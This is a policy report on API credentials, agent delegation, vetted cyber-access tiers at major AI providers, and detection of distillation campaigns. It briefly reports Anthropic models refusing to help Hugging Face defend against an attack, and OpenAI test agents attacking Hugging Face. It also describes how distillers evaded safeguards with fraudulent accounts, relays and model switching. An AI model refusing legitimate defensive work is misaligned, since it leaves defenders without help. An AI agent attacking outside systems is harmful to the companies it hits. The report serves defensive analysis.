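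Microsoft advises issuing keys to teams, each with a spending limit. This is easier to manage, but with 15 teams of 20, the company could trace a request only to a group of 20 people and would have to interrupt all of them to stop one. Team keys may be enough for an ordinary model, but for a restricted capability the company should be able to identify the individual.

The gateway can also attach a pseudonym to each request, such as a random number that always stands for the same researcher. The provider can then see that one person sent all 60 requests and ask the company to act against that person, without learning their name. But the provider has to trust the company to assign the numbers honestly, because a dishonest company could give a hundred strangers the same number or give one user a hundred different numbers.

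The gateway also has to keep its records long enough to answer a provider's questions. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period is 90 days. A provider might therefore ask about a request that is almost three months old, and a company whose gateway deletes its records after a week couldn't answer. The company can keep the user, time and identifier for 90 days without keeping the text of the requests, which reduces the loss of privacy. Google always logs administrative changes, but customers have to turn on the log of data access themselves.

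Individual credentials don't help much if an intruder steals the provider's key from the gateway and sends requests straight to the provider, since those requests never reach the gateway's log. The company can catch this by comparing the log with the provider's usage report. If the gateway recorded 12,000 requests in a day and the provider charged for 15,000, about 3,000 probably came from somewhere else. An allowlist that accepts the key only from the gateway's address would have blocked them, unless the intruder sent them from the gateway itself.

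### When an agent acts for a user

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes starting other agents. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to update a large program, and it sends 2,000 requests overnight from a data centre. If the agent uses her key, every request is logged as hers, and the provider can no longer rely on her usual working hours or network address to recognise her. The key also lets the agent do anything she can do, even if it is unrelated to the task.

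Giving the agent its own credential for the task is safer. The credential should identify both the agent and the engineer, cover only the models and tools the task needs, and expire when the work is done. It should never permit more than the engineer's credential does. If the company dismisses her, the agent's access should end at the same time as hers. If the agent starts other agents, each needs its own credential, linked to the first agent's credential as that one is linked to the engineer's.

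Ideally, a provider could check every step from the latest request back to the person who started the task. Ansari considered including such verified chains of delegation in the taxonomy but left them out because none of the four vendors studied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered them. Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs requests to use tools. When a customer's software sends the signed material back, the provider can tell whether anyone has altered it. But the signatures don't show who asked for the work, and outsiders can't verify them.

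The vendors let customers restrict which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. OpenAI also provides an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without affecting other systems, while the other three mostly leave this to the customer. For now, a company that wants to know which person is responsible for an agent's requests has to keep its own record of the chain connecting them.

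Some agents take instructions from people who have no credential. If a company lets an agent answer emails from the public, anyone, including a prohibited party, can get answers from the model behind it. The company could require correspondents to sign in, but that would be excessive for most customer service. It is simpler to give such an agent an ordinary model and keep restricted models for agents whose users have signed in.

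### What to do after a key leaks

The first step is to disable the leaked key. Companies sometimes hesitate because this also stops their own software, but the victim in Sysdig's October report was losing $10,000 an hour, so even a short delay can be expensive. If the key gives access to a restricted capability, money isn't the main concern, and the company should disable the key even if an important service goes down. Giving each application its own key in advance lets the company disable one key without stopping the other applications.

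Next, the company should save its own logs, and any that the provider will share, before they expire or an intruder deletes them. It also needs to find out how the key leaked. If a programmer published it by mistake, deleting the file isn't enough, because others may already have copied the key.

If the key came from a compromised server, the company shouldn't enter a new one there until it has rebuilt the server. In the RAGFlow case, the intruders had changed the software to send them every new provider key users entered. A company that replaced its keys on that server before rebuilding it would have given them the new keys too. A company that can't wait for the rebuild can run the service from a clean machine in the meantime.

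The company then replaces every other secret the intruder could have reached. For a gateway, this includes the keys for all model providers, the keys it issued to its users, its administrators' passwords and its database password. If the company replaced only the key that showed up on an unexpected bill, the intruder could still use the others.

The company should tell the provider early, without waiting to learn exactly what happened. The provider may be able to see whether the same network addresses are using other customers' keys, and can warn those customers. It also needs to know whether a prohibited party may have used a restricted model. To find out, the two companies should review all requests since the earliest date the key could have leaked. If a key appeared in public code on 1 March and somebody noticed on 20 March, they have 19 days of traffic to sort into the customer's requests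 and the stranger's. A complete gateway log makes this much easier, because any request missing from it probably came from the stranger.

When the service returns, its new credential should expire sooner and have fewer permissions and a lower spending limit than the old one. The provider can keep recording attempts to use the disabled key, which may reveal who still has a copy.

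## Giving vetted users more than the public gets

A provider that can tie requests to known customers can treat those customers differently. Vetted access gives users who have passed extra checks wider use of a model, or use with fewer safeguards. Much of the demand comes from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, so a filter that checks only the request has to allow both or block both.

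Refusing attackers and defenders alike can hurt the defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

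### Ways to offer one model at several levels

A provider can put a less restricted version of a model behind its own endpoint or under its own name, and check only whether an account is on that version's access list. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of its models trained for security work. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* notes that only members of OpenAI's higher tier can use it. The drawback is that the provider must run, test and guard a second version.

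Keeping one model and switching off filters for named accounts is cheaper than offering a separate model. The endpoint looks up what the account may do and applies the matching set of classifiers. But this doesn't change the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still see system messages that block or slow a request, and that the model itself may still refuse. Reducing the model's own refusals usually takes further training, which is probably one reason OpenAI has separate cyber models.

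Providers can also send flagged requests to a weaker model, as happens with Fable 5. OpenAI reroutes some cyber requests too, occasionally even for approved users. Rerouting suits customers the provider knows little about, because they still get an answer, but it is less suitable for a defender in the middle of an attack.

With any design, an error in the provider's records can give the wrong person access to the restricted version. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in the process that verified individuals for its cyber programme. It removed access from the affected accounts and asked their holders to reapply, presumably because some had gained access without a valid check.

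### Anthropic's three tiers

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with a short list of invited organisations. Separately, Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for customers who passed a review. These customers all had the same level of access until October, when Anthropic replaced it with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as they stood in early December.

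| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for such tests | The same for critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
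| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand causes delays | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for a kind of model that only about 40 companies could use in April. The tiers now differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards. Anthropic still forbids some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier.

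Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. Organisations also declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier no longer allows long-lived keys.

Red Team Access requires evidence of a record in security testing. A testing firm can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Companies that test their own systems must document their security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a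 public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what they can't do in the tier below. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) moves Glasswing members into this tier, and they don't need new approval for current models. If the 25-user limit also applies to them, a large partner will have to choose a small team.

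Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme requires by default, so Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption. As a result, Anthropic for now keeps no requests from members who use Bedrock.

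The grants don't appear to have a fixed end date, although Anthropic may narrow or withdraw them if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The October rules also extended each tier to future models, so an organisation approved in October gained access to Mythos 5.2 in November based on a review done before the model's release.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Botcrawl reported that the company aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) describes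 its two tiers, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive work with specialised models.

What a tier unlocks depends on the model. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these combinations among others:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only inside an organisation with Red approval | Fewer refusals |
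| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Astra shows how OpenAI widens access in stages. It was the first model the company planned to release that met its own threshold for "critical" cyber capability. Forlini reported on 1 September that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get its full cyber abilities at first, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It said it would extend this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards were calibrated correctly. Three months later it had done so only for Blue users in organisations that also had Red approval.

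An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. According to OpenAI, the applicant turns on a stricter form of account security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message, and registers a physical security key. The identity check begins after that. A member who later removes the key can lose approval and must repeat the identity check to regain it. Daybreak Red is for businesses. For GPT-6 Cyber, the customer's network address must also be on an allowlist.

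After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and with the newer models the user also has to turn it on for each request. Before GPT-6.1 Terra, software that left out this setting received the highest tier available to it, but with Terra it gets the standard safeguards. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denial by default to each request, so a security engineer's ordinary coding runs with the standard safeguards on.

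OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its extra identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google started its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with a security model called Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. This membership figure is clearer than OpenAI's aim, but it counts organisations rather than the people in them.

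Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, and gave it to Fairwind partners first. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google wanted early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get the model next, but Google had set no date for the public. Fairwind is therefore partly a way to give defenders a model before everyone else, while Daybreak Red mostly gives its members something the public isn't due to get.

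Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets rules for its partners, although Kovacs (2026) calls their access "guardrail-free" in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google checks the security history and ethical record of organisations that apply. Partners may use the models for defence or academic research, in tasks such as authorised attack simulations and malware analysis. Only a partner's internal security teams may have access, and each user must sign in individually with phishing-resistant authentication. The partner must also track what its employees do, so part of the record-keeping falls to an organisation that can identify its own staff but may be reluctant to report them.

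### Biology

Anthropic's cyber tiers do not lift its biology safeguards. The closest counterpart in biology is the company's plan to lift those safeguards on Mythos 5 for a few researchers.

The cyber programmes would be hard to copy for biology. A security tester can prove authority over a computer system, and software can compare a request with the list of systems the tester may attack. A question about how a virus spreads has no target system to check. A provider would have to rely more on the researcher's institution, for example by asking for its biosafety committee's approval and granting access only for the project the committee reviewed. Mistakes may also be harder to undo, because a company can patch a software flaw within days, while protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer.

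### The case for differential access

Differential access is the policy of shaping who can use advanced AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Its supporters complain that developers tend to restrict a capability for everyone because of the harm it could do, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Determined attackers can eventually get around restrictions by using open models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a model, or building their own if they have a state's resources. If defenders have to wait as long as everyone else, attackers may be the first to use the new capability.

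The policy has three main options, which grow stricter as the model becomes more dangerous. A developer can promote access by releasing a low-risk tool openly and helping important defenders adopt it. It can manage access by checking customers and controlling which capabilities each one gets. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can deny access by default and admit only a few organisations, or in the extreme case only itself and governments. Anthropic's Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are forms of managed access, and Specialized Access is close to denial by default.

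The choice also depends on how well the defending organisation can keep the tool secure and how many people rely on that organisation. A large software supplier may score highly on both. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who could use or protect a powerful hacking tool. For an organisation like that, it may be better for a few trusted specialists to hold the access and test its systems.

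How much differential access achieves depends on how long defenders' head start lasts. Suppose a widely used program has 600 serious flaws that a new model can find, and vetted defenders fix 100 of them a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 200 flaws remain for them to use. If a prohibited party gets into a vetted account after one month, 500 remain. Even a fixed flaw stays usable on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Differential access works best when defenders act quickly and the access conditions keep prohibited parties out, and it achieves little against an attacker who already has a comparable model.

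### Stolen accounts and unvetted staff

Critics can reply that vetted accounts are more attractive to thieves, because a stolen red-team account has fewer filters than an ordinary one.

The programmes therefore require better protection for these accounts. A physical security key works only with the genuine site, so a fake sign-in page captures nothing that a thief can use elsewhere. Replacing API keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers don't work until an administrator turns API keys off. OpenAI's allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber blocks requests from networks that aren't on it.

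These measures make theft much harder, though an intruder who controls an approved tester's computer could still use the model through it. Anthropic's software can reject a key that lasts too long, but Anthropic relies on customers to attest that they have run background checks on their staff. A provider could ask a sample of members for proof.

A related objection is that vetting an organisation doesn't vet its staff, as the reported misuse of Mythos Preview illustrates. Anthropic partly addresses this with its limits of 75 and 25 users and its rule that members of the two higher tiers may add only people from the team named in the application. If each user again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 7% for an organisation with 75 users and 2.5% for one with 25.

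Across 200 organisations of 25 users each, however, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. The limits reduce the number of leaks and make each one easier to trace, but a provider running a programme this large should expect some. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user, so a small company's bookkeeper gets the same relaxed safeguards as its security engineer.

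### Small defenders and foreign agencies

The evidence that wins approval tends to favour organisations with certificates, public records and time to fill in forms. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning, and the researcher received approval within three hours. The newsletter infers that Anthropic looks for public work connected to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. A capable administrator at a school probably has no such work to cite.

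Some applicants fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their work. In the OpenAI forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who earns rewards for reporting flaws), describes an identity check that kept failing and restarting. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user passed the document check but OpenAI still refused access, and its support staff said they couldn't find out why. The user says Anthropic's programme had verified them immediately. These two accounts are only anecdotes. Support staff can't override a decision, as with OpenAI's ordinary verification. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

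The companies have done a fair amount for small defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals in their lower tiers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that state and local governments can register for training and technical help. For an organisation without security staff, this help is likely to matter more than the access. Flynn says Google has funded 35 clinics that give free hands-on support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities.

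Small organisations can also benefit through a specialist. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's systems if the firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives only reviewed results. By December it had also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts, because these would give unvetted people access to the model.

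Access is a harder problem for foreign agencies. Anthropic considers whether the law where an organisation operates could compel it to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but they count against many national cyber agencies, which are often part of an intelligence service or work closely with one. The US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access may also worry foreign agencies, because it gives another country influence over their defensive tools.

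There are some signs of openness. Google names national cyber authorities among its priorities, and Anthropic has a route for government red teams and says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the UK's AI Security Institute, but that access was for evaluating the model and doesn't help the UK patch its hospitals' systems. When a provider can't offer foreign agencies the model, it could meet more of the need by offering them the findings about their own systems.

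### Designing a tier

In practice, the provider approves an organisation, and the organisation's administrator then chooses who gets access. The provider's decision should be independent of sales. OpenAI partly addresses this by stating that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. The administrator's choice should also have limits, such as a named team and a maximum number of users. For the most dangerous capabilities, a government can help vet applicants because it may know things about them that the provider can't find out. The provider should tell applicants if a government is involved.

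A grant should cover only what the work requires. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a grant applies only to the workspaces an administrator assigns it to, and only while they meet its requirements. Anthropic doesn't allow grants in the default workspace, where new projects might get access by accident. A grant also shouldn't extend to new models unless someone decides that it should. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is therefore safer than Anthropic's automatic extension to new models, although it makes customers wait longer for each release.

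When access has an end date, somebody has to ask whether the customer still needs it. Renewals take staff time, which a provider can estimate in advance. With 650 partners and three hours per renewal, annual renewals take 1,950 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee, and quarterly renewals take 7,800 hours, or about four. A sensible compromise is to renew the highest tier every quarter and the others once a year, and to let access lapse if nobody replies.

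The log should record the tier in force for each request, along with the user, time and model. Without the tier, a reviewer can't tell whether a request for a working exploit was permitted, because the same text may be routine for a red team but prohibited for everyone else in the company. The log should also point to the written permission for the test. A customer that objects to having its requests stored can keep the text on its own servers, as long as the path stays monitored.

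A grant that follows these choices might allow twelve named testers at a bank to use one model against the bank's own systems until 31 March, from two network addresses and with physical security keys. If the bank buys a competitor in February and wants to test that company's systems too, it has to ask for a new grant.

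## Watching use and withdrawing access

An account can pass every check at sign-up and still serve a prohibited party. Its owner may have rented out their identity, a thief may have copied its key, or the customer may be using the model's answers to train another model, which no identity document would reveal. After sign-up, the provider has to judge the account by how it is used.

### What a provider can observe

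Requests and answers are the most direct evidence, but a single request often reveals little. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any company might send that prompt, but if variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, somebody is probably collecting training data.

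A provider can measure the volume and timing of use without reading its content. In September 2026, three US security agencies published a list of warning signs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the list includes round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and single subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a whole company. Payment records and links between accounts provide more evidence.

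| Signal | What may point to a prohibited party | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Many variations of one prompt, all aimed at the same skill | A researcher running a benchmark |
| Volume | A new account that reaches its limit at once | A firm moving a finished product from another provider |
| Timing | Steady use day and night | An agent working overnight, or a team in several time zones |
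| Payment | One card that pays for many accounts | A university paying for its staff |
| Links between accounts | Accounts that start, stop and change models together | Colleagues who use the same software |

Links between accounts matter most when a prohibited party spreads its requests thinly. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI sent about 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day. A volume limit low enough to catch those accounts would also catch most honest customers.

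### Combining the signals

Since every signal has an innocent explanation, a provider needs a way to combine them. One method starts with the share of accounts that are prohibited and adjusts it for each signal, based on how much more common the signal is among prohibited accounts than among honest ones.

Suppose one account in 1,000 is prohibited, so the odds are 1 to 999. If round-the-clock use is 20 times as common among prohibited accounts as among others, seeing it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%. If the account also shares a payment card with many others, and this is 30 times as common among prohibited accounts, the probability rises to about 38%. If its prompts are also highly repetitive, and this is 50 times as common among prohibited accounts, the probability rises to about 97%.

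The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, and often they aren't. An honest company's automated service, for example, will produce both round-the-clock use and repetitive prompts because it is automated. If, among accounts that already show the other two signals, repetitive prompts are only five times as common in prohibited accounts as in honest ones, the final probability is 75%. A provider that closed such accounts automatically would be wrong one time in four, though it would expect to be wrong one time in thirty.

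Once staff have confirmed that one account is prohibited, they can recheck every account linked to it. A shared payment card is fairly good grounds for suspicion, but a shared network address is much weaker evidence because a whole student residence may use the same one.

### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the laboratories mainly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and tool use.

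The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to find connections between them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Information attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but it published only a description of this evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

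Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider can therefore expect a new model to attract distillation from its first day, before staff know what normal use looks like.

The September report named seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures cover different periods, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Daily averages are a fairer comparison.

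| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

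DeepSeek's total was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The figures are far larger than February's, though some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the exchanges it recognises.

A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rival models improved as a result. Anthropic argues that the laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on distillation, and therefore doesn't prove that US controls on chip exports have failed. Anthropic has supported those controls and competes with the laboratories it accuses, so this claim needs more independent support than its counts of accounts do.

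### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made a broader accusation in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Five of the six companies also appear on Anthropic's list.

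Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) had already reported a similar warning in April from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser. Lawfare doubted that the plan announced then would frighten the laboratories. It also mentioned that Google, like Anthropic, had complained, reporting an attack on Gemini with 100,000 queries. The September advisory added which models each company had targeted and for which skills.

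It contains less evidence than those details suggest. The agencies list models and capabilities, but the list for DeepSeek doesn't fit the dates they give. They say DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The error doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the list as a precise record.

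The agencies also say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory also draws on industry disclosures, so it isn't entirely independent of what Anthropic had already published.

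Outsiders have examined one allegation a little more closely. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which it presented on 16 July 2026. By then, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days because of the suspension in June. That is long enough to collect data for the last stages of training, but K3 probably acquired most of its knowledge earlier. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence for the allegation, but a model can also learn to do this from the many Claude conversations on the internet. Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*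 reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence when the White House first made the claim in July.

Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that none of the six companies immediately answered a request for comment. China's embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the development of the country's AI industry, and its commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound". Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to self-reliance. In these replies, the officials denied the conclusion but did not address the accounts, payments or traffic.

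### Counting the relays

The laboratories often reached the models through relays. In February, Anthropic described one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Relays also serve individuals in places where a provider doesn't offer its models.

The security company Team Cymru tried to count the relays from outside. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data, and later more than 80,000. All but 58 of the first group ran one of two known programs. The researchers presumably recognised relays by their software. If so, the count leaves out any that were built differently. The later increase may reflect a longer search as well as new relays, so it doesn't show how fast the number of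 relays grew.

The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Even if the largest host removed all its relays, nearly nine tenths would remain.

Team Cymru also looked at the traffic of one cluster in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4.

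The researchers couldn't see prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether this was distillation. They considered the large uploads consistent with large-scale automated querying. But ordinary programming produces the same pattern, because a coding tool typically sends the model the whole conversation and many files with each request and gets back a few lines. The measurement is good evidence that many relays exist and that people in China use them, but weak evidence of what those people do with the models.

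Team Cymru gave the addresses to the affected providers. A provider can match them against its logs to find the accounts behind each relay, then examine the content that Team Cymru couldn't see.

### From a recheck to a ban

A provider's response should depend on how sure it is that something is wrong and how much harm a delay could do. The mildest response is a recheck, in which the provider asks for a document, a new payment method or an explanation of the traffic. This takes an honest customer a few minutes, and a thief with a stolen key usually can't pass it. Someone who has rented an identity, though, may be able to get its owner to repeat the check.

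Throttling means lowering the rate at which an account can send requests. It works well against distillation, which needs large amounts of data. A laboratory that wants a million answers in 30 days needs 34 accounts if each can send 1,000 requests a day, and 334 if each can send 100. The extra accounts cost money and create more links between accounts for the provider to find. Throttling also slows honest companies with heavy traffic, so a provider should let them ask staff to raise the limit.

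A provider can also restrict what a suspicious account gets. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, since it teaches a method as well as a result. On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that, according to Anthropic, the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. At that rate, an engineer's agent that sends 2,000 requests overnight could still face up to two mistaken blocks on average, and one may be enough to stop the job.

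Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, and a fall in recognised extraction can also mean that distillers have become harder to recognise. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company expects a lasting contest with distillers and hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Some distillers also switch models. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another developer. Restricting only the newest model would therefore have shifted some of the extraction to other models instead of stopping it.

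The US agencies recommend a more controversial restriction: subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, or sending their requests to a weaker model. An altered answer might contain shallower reasoning, for example, or reach the right result by a different route. The agencies say the provider shouldn't tell suspected distillers, because they would then look for another way in, but should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

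Secrecy makes mistakes much harder to correct. When Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, the user gets a notice and can complain. A company that gets worse answers without being told may blame its own software or make decisions based on those answers. SecureWorld warns that behavioural signals may not distinguish a distiller from a large business customer or a benchmarking project, and that any heavy user may now wonder whether it is getting the full model. A reasonable compromise would be to make secret changes only briefly, after staff have reviewed the account, and never in ways that make an answer false.

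Another defence, called differential privacy, adds controlled random noise to the model's answers, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model's abilities from them. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate for every user.

Bans work best when the provider closes a whole group of linked accounts at once. If it closes them one at a time, the distiller can work out which behaviour gave each account away, and Anthropic says that new accounts replace banned ones. But the distiller keeps collecting answers while the provider identifies the linked accounts. For a restricted capability such as advanced cyber work, a provider should probably close the first account immediately and accept that it will learn less about the others.

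Finally, the provider can report what it found to other companies and to the authorities. The agencies suggest sharing network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. SecureWorld objects that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing information on this scale, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it. The Insider reports, however, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on copying attempts in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agencies want cloud platforms and companies that resell access to several models to take part too.

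### How quickly a ban has to come

Many relay operators work for profit, so a provider can try to make relaying unprofitable. Suppose a reseller spends $20 to set up an account, including the identity and the payment method, and then earns $5 a day from it after other costs. The reseller recovers the $20 after 20 ÷ 5 = 4 days, and loses money if the provider closes the account sooner.

If stricter sign-up checks make each account cost $60, the limit rises to 60 ÷ 5 = 12 days, which gives the monitoring team three times as long to find each account. If the team catches a fixed share of the remaining accounts each day, it would need to catch 25% a day to keep the average lifetime to four days, but only about 8% a day to keep it to twelve.

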